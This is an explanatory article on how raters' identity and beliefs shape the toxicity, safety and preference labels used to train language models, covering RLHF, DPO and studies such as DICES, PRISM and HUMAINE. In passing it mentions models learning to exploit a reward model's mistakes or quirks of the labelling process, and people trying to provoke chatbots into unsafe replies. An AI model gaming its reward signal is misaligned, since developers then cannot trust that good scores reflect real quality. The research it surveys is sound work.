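# Who rates the answers: how annotators' identity shapes preference data, and methods that model their disagreement

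## How human ratings become a training signal

Language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. A model trained this way can continue a web page, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions or refrain from abuse. Developers therefore add a later stage, in which people judge the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model toward the outputs they approved. These people are called raters, or often annotators or labellers, and all the raters who contribute to a dataset make up its rater pool. The classifiers that flag abusive posts in comment moderation also learn from examples that people have marked.

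Raters often disagree about what is toxic, what is safe and which of two answers is better. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but some may come from differences in age, ethnicity, politics or personal outlook. When it does, a developer who merges the ratings into one signal decides, perhaps unintentionally, whose views the system will follow.

### Labels and comparisons

A rater can judge one text at a time, such as whether a comment is toxic or an answer is safe, and give it a label, which is either a yes or no or a point on a scale. A rater can also read two responses to the same request and pick the better one, which gives a comparison.

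OpenAI collected both kinds for InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters score each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. For the comparisons, each rater ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. The team then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gave six comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine.

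Labeling a comment as toxic or not requires a threshold, and two people can disagree about where toxicity starts even when they agree that one comment is ruder than another. Comparing two answers requires no threshold, but it records only which answer the annotator preferred, and both may be terrible. The wording of the question also matters. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained sexual or violent content.

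### From a rating to a trained model

InstructGPT is old by the standards of the field, but its pipeline shows where human judgement enters and where it stops.

Raters first judge a model's answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose them partly for how well they recognised and handled sensitive material, and partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a practice task. Selecting for agreement filters out some disagreement before anyone has measured it.

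Next, when several raters have judged the same item, developers commonly merge their answers into one label. Ouyang and colleagues mostly skipped this step because, to save money, they had only one person label most comparisons. Raters can still disagree under that arrangement, but the disagreement is spread across items. For example, one rater might prefer the blunt answer to one prompt while another prefers the gentle answer to a similar prompt, and these preferences have to be reconciled in the next step.

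The developer then fits a model to the judgements. Labels on single texts train a classifier, which estimates the probability that a new text is toxic or unsafe. Comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. OpenAI's reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), altered to output a score instead of words. It learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts.

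The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point so that it does not drift into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this step, with the reward model's scores in place of human labels.

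The method worked well enough that raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A rater supplies choices and a reward model produces scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

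P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting works in the opposite direction, inferring scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 when a rater picked A and 1.31 when a rater picked B. The procedure adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(73/27), or about 1.

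A developer can also do without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective, a high score minus a penalty for drift, and worked out what the ideal language model under that objective would look like. Its probabilities determine the scores, up to a constant c that is the same for every response to a given prompt:

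r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + c

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y, π₀(y) is the probability before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so c cancels. The result is a rule for training the language model directly on the comparisons, called direct preference optimization (DPO).

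Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the response a rater chose and halved the probability of the one they rejected. The implied score gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln ½), about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance of the recorded choice. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with a separate reward model. DPO does little to address disagreement among raters, because it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

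### Majority vote, averaging and the one true answer

Suppose three of five raters call a comment toxic. A majority vote records the comment as "toxic", just as if all five had agreed. Averaging records 0.6, which shows that the raters split but not who was on which side. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to AI training, many prominent systems also reduce raters' comparisons between answers to majority choices before fitting a model to them, and discard the split as noise.

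The case for merging ratings assumes that there is one true answer and that disagreement is error around it. Where that holds, as when raters check whether a summary left out a date that the article contains, merging is plainly right. If each rater is correct 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is correct about 94% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies when nobody makes a mistake but 20% of the population finds a phrase insulting. A majority of five randomly chosen raters will label the phrase "not insulting" about 94% of the time. In this case, though, adding raters makes the minority's view more likely to disappear from the result.

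A reward model makes the same assumption less visibly. The score gap of 1 fits 100 people who each lean mildly toward A and pick it 73% of the time, but it fits equally well if 73 people always want A and 27 always want B. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth, but that when raters really differ, the fit becomes a kind of vote. In the idealised case, this vote ranks responses as the Borda count does.

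Early experimenters knew the assumption was shaky. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent, because many comparisons had no clear right answer. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. That figure does not distinguish mistakes from differences in values, and neither could the training data, because most comparisons had only one rater. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and added that the average preference may not be the right target where raters disagree.

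### Two meanings of bias

In-group bias is a rater's tendency to judge speech by or about their own group differently from other speech. For example, a party supporter might mark an insult against that party's voters as toxic, but not the same insult when it targets the rival party's voters.

Rater-pool bias is a trained model's tendency to follow the views of the groups that supplied most of its ratings. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of these raters, and to their own through the written instructions, rather than to human values in general. If the raters in such a pool share a sense of when a joke goes too far, a model trained on their ratings will tend to apply that standard to users everywhere.

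Either bias can occur without the other. Raters in a pool split evenly between two parties may strongly favor their own side, but with these biases largely canceling out. A model trained on ratings from a single country will learn that country's manners even if the raters show no in-group bias.

OpenAI ran a check that bears on the second kind. It hired more raters, who had contributed no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did. It also split the original raters into five sets and trained reward models on four sets at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out raters with 69.6%. So the models had learned more than a few individuals' quirks. The results are much weaker evidence about groups of people, because the new raters came from the same vendors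 and the five sets came from the same small team.

### What human raters still do in 2026

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) still call RLHF "arguably the most common approach" to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. But human ratings are now used alongside written principles and AI graders, models that judge other models' outputs.

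Anthropic has gone furthest in describing this. It trains its Claude models on a document that sets out their intended values and behaviour, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that this document plays a crucial role in training. Fortune (2026) reported that the model critiques and revises its own responses using the principles, so training does not rely solely on human feedback. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude also ranks possible responses for training later models, a job that contractors did for InstructGPT. Anthropic still uses human workers, however. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that it engages them through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The passage on these workers does not give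 their number or backgrounds.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as a target for both training and evaluation. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning helps it follow written policies, but the card's section on training does not mention human trainers. The system card for the earlier GPT-5.6 does list material from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data that the company, its vendors and experienced professionals created, alongside synthetic data from its own models. These descriptions are too general to show how many of the people compare responses and how many write examples.

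Google is more explicit about the type of data, but not about the raters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for the later stage of training, and Google (2026) used the same words in a training-data summary for the European Union.

AI models also do some of the checking, a practice that goes back at least to GPT-4. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI used classifiers built on GPT-4 itself to test outputs against human-written rules. Anthropic (2026) now measures political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides, and uses another Claude model to grade the answers.

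The question of whose judgement counts remains, because somebody has to write the principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is a product of combining people's preferences. OpenAI concedes that models often work in situations where no single moral answer would satisfy everyone, and reports that dozens of people have directly contributed text to the Model Spec. About as many people rated outputs for InstructGPT.

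### The decisions a builder faces

Anyone who collects ratings has to decide four things, and a careless choice early on can rule out options later.

- Whom to ask, and how many people per item. A team of 40 is small enough for researchers to answer each rater's questions, but it cannot represent everyone whom the system will affect. One rater per item is cheapest and leaves disagreement on that item invisible.
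- How to model disagreement. The builder can treat it as noise around one score, or can predict each rater's judgement, a range of scores, or several separate scores. The alternatives generally need a dataset that keeps the individual judgements, and often a record of who made each one. A majority vote taken before storage throws that away.
- How to combine the views. Counting every rating equally is also a choice of weights, and it favours whoever is most numerous in the pool. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. Jury learning, a later method, lets the builder choose the mix of raters who decide.
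- How to check the result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns against evaluating a model with the same raters who trained it: good marks show that the training fitted those raters, and the model may have learned to exploit quirks of the labelling process. A builder worried about rater-pool bias needs judges from outside the pool, and enough of them from each group to report the results separately.

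## Whether raters' identity and beliefs change toxicity labels

Different people often give the same comment different toxicity labels, which is a reason to recruit a varied rater pool. The size and even the direction of the difference depend on the comment. In studies that measured both, raters' attitudes tended to affect labels more than their race or gender did.

### Attitudes and three kinds of post

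Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two online studies with American raters. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of each kind:

- Anti-Black posts expressed racial prejudice without swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference".
- Posts in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans, contained neither prejudice nor swearing.
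- Vulgar posts contained swearwords but attacked nobody. One complained about mosquito bites.

The raters scored each post for offensiveness and for racism. They then answered questions about seven attitudes: support for free offensive speech, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, language purism (the belief that there is one correct English), empathy and altruism. *Annotators with Attitudes* measured racist beliefs by whether raters agreed with statements from an established scale, such as that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

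In the second study, which was closer to ordinary data collection, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Each post had six raters: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. Unlike in the first study, an anti-Black post or a post in African American English could also be vulgar.

The table shows how two rater traits related to ratings of racism. The first column gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The second gives regression coefficients, which are on a different scale, so only the signs can be compared between columns.

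| Rater trait and kind of post | 641 raters, 15 posts | 173 raters, 571 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs, anti-Black posts | −0.574 | −0.185 |
| Conservative, anti-Black posts | −0.441 | not significant |
| Racist beliefs, African American English | 0.089 | not significant |
| Conservative, African American English | 0.076 (borderline) | 0.206 |

Raters with more racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less racist in both studies. In the first, the correlation was −0.574, so these beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. Conservative raters also gave these posts lower racism scores, but only in the first study.

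Sap and colleagues also report, on much weaker evidence, that conservative raters and those with racist beliefs found African American English more toxic. In the first study, racist beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation in racism ratings, and no trait predicted how offensive people found posts in this dialect. In the second, conservatives rated such posts as more offensive and more racist, but racist beliefs had only a borderline link with offensiveness. Some of those posts were vulgar, and conservatives in the first study tended to rate vulgar posts in general as more offensive (a correlation of 0.171), so they may have been reacting partly to swearing rather than dialect. The largest gap was for posts containing a reclaimed form of a racial slur, which conservatives rated as considerably more racist.

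Raters' race made less difference. On average, Black raters rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters rated them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to find it more offensive.

### Whose ratings a deployed detector resembles

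Sap and colleagues then scored the 571 posts with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, to check whether its scores matched some raters' judgements better than others'. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who held stronger racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who held weaker ones. On posts in African American English, the scores were 0.08 closer to white raters' ratings than to Black raters' ratings.

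Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056 and 0.07), and Sap and colleagues call the exercise a pilot. They read the first result as a sign that the detector underestimates anti-Black toxicity. But a correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can't show that the detector's scores are too low. People low in racist beliefs may also have rated nearly all of these posts as very racist, which would leave little variation for any detector to match. The comparison suggests rater-pool bias, but it does not show who rated the detector's training data.

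### Raters judging comments about their own group

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of American raters: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither.

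Goyal and colleagues report odds ratios, which here divide the control pool's odds of applying a label by another pool's. The odds are the chance that a rater applies the label divided by the chance that the rater does not. A ratio below 1 means the control pool applied the label less often.

| Label | Control against LGBTQ pool | Control against African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
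| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean the control pool called 9.6% toxic. With 382,500 sets of ratings, even a gap that small is statistically significant.

The pools disagreed more on individual comments than their averages suggest, and in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's mean toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. One commenter remarked sarcastically that a suspect was not "brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter pointedly noted that a killer was black and the victims white. All of the African American raters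 called that comment toxic, and none of the control raters did.

Of the comments with such large gaps, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of those where the pools' averages matched. Goyal and colleagues argue that this supports using specialised pools for comments that mention identity groups. It may, but these comments could also divide people within each pool. Two random sets of five control raters would sometimes differ by a point too, and the comparison doesn't show how often.

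Goyal and colleagues also trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings. The LGBTQ pool's classifier did best on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors. It ranked a toxic example above a harmless one 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the control pool's classifier and 71% for the African American pool's. But it did worst on ordinary news comments. The African American pool's classifier was also worse than the control pool's at recognising harmless comments containing "gay" or "queer", so expertise about one group evidently does not carry over to another.

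### What 17,280 raters flagged

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) instead used a very large general pool. They had 17,280 Americans rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters per comment and 107,620 comments in all. The sample deliberately included many borderline comments, and raters disagreed to some degree on 85% of the sample.

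The team estimated how each trait changed the odds of a rater calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters, 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important (compared with those who considered it unimportant), and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. They were only 1.13 times as high for racial or ethnic minority raters, and were lower, at 0.78 times, for people who had witnessed toxic content. If a rater in the comparison group flagged 20% of comments, these ratios imply that an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would flag about 29% and a minority rater about 22%.

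The figures on past experience need some caution, because people answered those questions after rating the comments, which may have coloured their answers.

Gender made no significant difference, and neither did being conservative rather than liberal. The political result is compatible with that of Sap and colleagues. If conservatives are more lenient about prejudice and stricter about swearing, the two effects can cancel out over a random mix of comments, and a study that estimates one overall effect for each trait would miss both.

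Kumar and colleagues also adjusted the threshold at which Perspective API flags a comment. Setting it for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% when they set it for each demographic group. This was an early sign that demographics predict little about an individual. Their ratings were later used to train a jury-learning model.

### How to test for in-group bias

Suppose LGBTQ raters give higher toxicity scores than others to comments attacking LGBTQ people. That could be in-group bias, or these raters could simply be stricter about everything. Telling the two apart requires ratings from members and non-members on both comments that target the group and comments that do not. The following averages, on a scale from 0 to 4, are invented:

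| | Other comments | Comments targeting the group |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Members | 1.2 | 2.1 |

On comments targeting the group, members score 0.6 higher. But they score 0.2 higher on other comments as well, so only the remaining 0.4 is specific to their own group. A regression estimates the same quantity and its uncertainty:

score = b₀ + b₁·G + b₂·T + b₃·(G × T) + u + v + error

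G is 1 if the rater belongs to the group, T is 1 if the comment targets the group, and each is 0 otherwise. b₁ is members' general strictness (0.2 here), b₂ is how much higher non-members score comments targeting the group (0.5), and b₃, the interaction, is the in-group effect (0.4). A negative b₃ would mean that members are more lenient about such comments than their general strictness predicts. For yes-or-no labels, the same terms go into a logistic regression, which models the odds of a "yes".

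The terms u and v allow for each rater's own strictness and each comment's own severity. Without u, the model treats 20 ratings from one harsh person as 20 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) re-analysed POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments whose original analysis had found demographic differences. After adding a term for each rater, they found no demographic trait with a clear effect of its own, and they suggest that the added term may explain why their result differs. A careful version of the in-group test also lets each rater react differently to comments about the group, because otherwise the model understates the uncertainty around b₃.

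Comments should go to raters at random. In another dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters' apparent difference in reaction to slang and misspellings was an accident of which comments they had received. The timing of identity questions may matter too. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment on ambiguous hate speech in which the control group discloses its identity only after labelling, so that thinking about identity cannot influence the labels.

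### What the direct comparisons found

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, come closest to running this test on a large scale. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has about 136,000 labels from 8,472 American raters and records the raters' traits and the groups each post targets. For each of 29 traits, they compared how raters with and without the trait labeled posts targeting people who have it.

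The labels differed significantly for 16 of the 29 traits, at a loose threshold of p < 0.1. Raters with the trait were harsher in ten cases and more lenient in six. Most differences were modest. On Giorgi and colleagues' measure, a typical value was at most 0.25 in either direction, meaning one side gave the harsher label in no more than about five of every eight disagreements. The differences were much larger for some groups, including transgender raters, older raters and Mormons.

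This comparison does not subtract members' general strictness, so it corresponds to the 0.6 in the invented example, not the 0.4. That matters for the older raters, because they were harsher than younger ones about posts targeting many different groups. The significance test also treated the pooled labels as independent, although each rater supplied about 17 of them. So the study shows that in-group differences vary in direction, but it probably overstates how many of them are real.

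Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, used the same corpus to test whether white raters and raters of colour respond to different wording in comments about people of colour. They represented each comment's meaning as a list of numbers and let the effect of those numbers vary with the rater's race. This explained 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for meaning and race separately. White raters seemed to respond more to explicitly attacking language, and raters of colour to material that depended on context, such as disputes in Spanish.

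This is weak evidence about raters because the hate-speech score already corrected for each rater's strictness, the analysis treated every rating as independent, and the wording that separated the groups changed when the researchers represented meaning in a different way.

Tests of this kind also treat each group as uniform. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that dividing raters into members and outsiders misses the disagreement within communities. An average b₃ near zero could mean that members agree with everyone else, or that half find a word affectionate and half find it insulting.

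### Differences between countries

All of these studies used raters in the United States. D3CODE, a dataset that Davani and colleagues released in 2024, includes raters from several world regions, in countries such as Egypt and China. It also records their moral foundations, meaning how much weight they give to concerns such as protecting people from harm or treating everyone equally. Maurer and colleagues analysed about 139,000 toxicity ratings from 4,309 of these raters, an average of about 32 ratings per comment.

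The researchers split the raters at random into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each separately. Care, the concern for protecting vulnerable people from harm, was the only trait with a clear effect of its own in both halves. Country mattered in combination with other traits. Among Egyptian raters, for example, the labelling pattern depended on age and on perceived social status.

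About half of the effects appeared in both halves of the rater pool. In one half, but not the other, Egyptian raters responded differently to abusive words. A developer who had recruited only that half might have made a rule about Egyptian users that a second sample of Egyptians rating the same comments would not have supported.

### Which findings hold across datasets

Maurer and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to four datasets: POPQUORN, Measuring Hate Speech, D3CODE and the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. They considered up to 19 rater traits and more than 300 text features, and used a method that pushes small or uncertain effects toward zero.

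In POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, demographic traits had a clear effect only in combination with other traits or with the content of the text. In POPQUORN, hateful words influenced older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower scores than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher scores than younger liberals. The combinations that had an effect differed across datasets.

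In three samples of Kumar and colleagues' data, the only individual traits with clear effects every time were whether raters were fine with seeing a particular comment and whether they wanted it removed. The original findings about LGBTQ+ or religious raters could still hold. Those two questions are close to asking for the toxicity rating again, and if being LGBTQ+ makes someone less willing to see a comment, adjusting for that willingness removes the effect of identity. The samples also covered only about 16% of the data, so smaller effects were harder to detect.

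Setting the two largest American studies side by side shows how unstable the demographic results are:

| Rater trait | Kumar and colleagues, toxicity | Giorgi and colleagues, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | Flag more | Flag less |
| Highly educated | Flag more | Flag less (PhD holders) |
| Religious | Flag more | Flag more |
| LGBTQ+ | Flag more | Gay raters and transgender women flag more; lesbian and non-binary raters and transgender men flag less |

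Religion is the one trait in the table on which the two studies agree. Experience of online abuse may also be a fairly dependable predictor. *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected judgements of how harmful prompts to AI systems were, found it among the strongest predictors of higher ratings, consistent with Kumar and colleagues' result for harassment targets. The conflicts over age and education could come from differences in the questions, comments or comparison groups, and the published analyses do not show which. A developer therefore cannot safely apply a correction for "young raters" from one dataset to another.

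## Whether raters' identity changes safety and preference ratings of chatbots

Rating a chatbot's reply involves more than rating a single comment, because the reply is part of a conversation and raters often compare it with replies from other models. Raters' identity affects these judgements too, but the size of the effect varies widely. Most Black raters found a chatbot's reply about a lynching tree unsafe and most white raters did not, while people of different ages and nationalities gave nearly the same everyday advice on average.

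### A hundred raters per conversation

Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups on any one conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations for *DICES Dataset*. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters, of whom 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

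In the conversations, people tried to provoke an AI chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe". Just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation in which a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they returned. 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. If a developer had taken a majority vote of only five people, the label would have been "unsafe" about 25% of the time if they answered like the white raters, and about 84% of the time if they answered like the Black raters.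 This striking example shows how far groups can diverge, rather than how far they usually do. Across all the conversations, race on its own made no clear difference to how often people said "unsafe".

A group can still have a shared outlook without being stricter on average. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measures this by dividing the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. In the DICES data, the ratio was 1.26 for white men and 1.14 for Latine raters. The team estimated what chance alone would produce by repeatedly shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculating the agreement. The traits that mattered differed between DICES and a dataset of social media comments, so a developer can't assume that the same traits need balancing in every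 dataset.

Raters' training and job also matter. Aroyo and colleagues found that in-house safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the same 350 conversations. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and only 4% safe when the crowd called them unsafe. Majority voting probably accounts for part of this gap, because a conversation that 40% of raters find unsafe is labelled safe.

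### Intersecting identities

Race may matter in combination with other traits even if it makes little difference alone. To test this, Homan and colleagues added 990 conversations rated by people in the United States and India, for a total of about 101,000 ratings from 252 people. They fitted a regression with terms for each rater's strictness and each conversation's severity, and let the effect of race vary with gender, age and education.

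South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a safety problem, and East Asian women were less likely. A longer version of the study, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* by Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), found that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe.

These results have several weaknesses. The category "South Asian" mixes ethnicity with living in India, so the result for South Asian women could partly reflect a difference between countries. Only ten raters were Indigenous. Those without a college education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report a problem, but the uncertainty range runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The longer version also contradicts itself on age, reporting in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts and in another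 that younger raters called more conversations unsafe.

Combinations of traits also add little overall. Leaving aside the terms for individual raters and conversations, the regression explained 28.1% of the variation without the combinations and 29.7% with them. The 28.1% includes the effect of switching to a different set of conversations partway through the project, so demographics account for only part of it.

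### Which model people prefer

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied preferences rather than safety. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who first described their backgrounds and values and then talked with 21 language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with their favourite model.

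The UK and US samples roughly match those countries' censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants across the whole dataset skew white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

Groups differed in what they asked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested many such links between traits and topics and found that 11% were significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. These differences complicate any comparison of preferences, since a model may do badly with one group simply by being weak on that group's favourite topics.

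However, the topics people raise do not fully explain why their preferences differ. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked much the same question, whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed when the question was the same.

Model rankings changed with where the raters lived. Compared with their overall ranks, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional shifts may be noise. Rankings also changed with the kind of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

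Kirk and colleagues also looked for features of the answers that raised or lowered scores. People preferred longer answers, lists, and answers that ended with a question. They disliked answers in which the chatbot said it was an AI without opinions, and disliked refusals even more. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

### Who chooses the model and who is content with it

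Kirk and colleagues also used the PRISM data to test what happens when one group of raters chooses a model for everyone. They drew a panel of raters at random and selected the model that the panel rated highest on average. They then measured other people's satisfaction with that model by its average rating and by how often people picked it as the best of the opening answers. They repeated this many times with panels of different sizes and compositions.

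Smaller panels more often chose a model that the population liked less. Panels of 100 men did worse for the American population as a whole than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do better than representative panels for the whole population, but they left non-white people worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panel.

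No panel could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. The exact figures are out of date, since the conversations took place in late 2023 and the models had instructions to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. But the problem with the all-white panel could arise wherever a majority's tastes differ from a minority's.

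### Age, ethnicity and politics on a leaderboard

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, has since run a much larger comparison called HUMAINE. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models at once. Participants chose the topic and sent both models the same three or more messages. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities.

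To turn these choices into rankings, the team extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups. The advantage of model A over model B for a given rater is

η = (θ(A) − θ(B)) + (u(A) − u(B)) / √3

Here θ is a model's general score, and u is the sum of three adjustments, one each for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. If young people like model A more than other age groups do, the age part of u(A) is positive for young raters. Because the adjustments are only added together, this analysis can't detect a preference specific to, say, older Black raters.

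Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth and tenth, respectively, among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did better with older people in both countries.

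Rank shifts can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in votes could move one of them several places. Each demographic group also supplied few comparisons per pair of models. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each group they recruited, and 28 models form 378 pairs, so each pair received five to seven comparisons on average. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which reanalyses a later version of the data, keeps only 15 models so that each group has enough connected comparisons. Even then, the smallest ethnic group supplied 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair. The age result is more believable than the other two because it is larger and the pattern for Magistral and Gemini appeared in both countries.

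HUMAINE is weak evidence about safety. Raters declared a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations gave raters little to judge. Groups could disagree sharply about safety without the disagreement appearing in such data.

### Answers that raters never see

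Preference data can also hide differences between people because raters can choose only from the answers they are shown. Suppose two people tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One wants an answer that draws on their faith, and the other wants a secular one. If the models produce only secular answers, both will choose a secular answer, and the data will show no difference between them.

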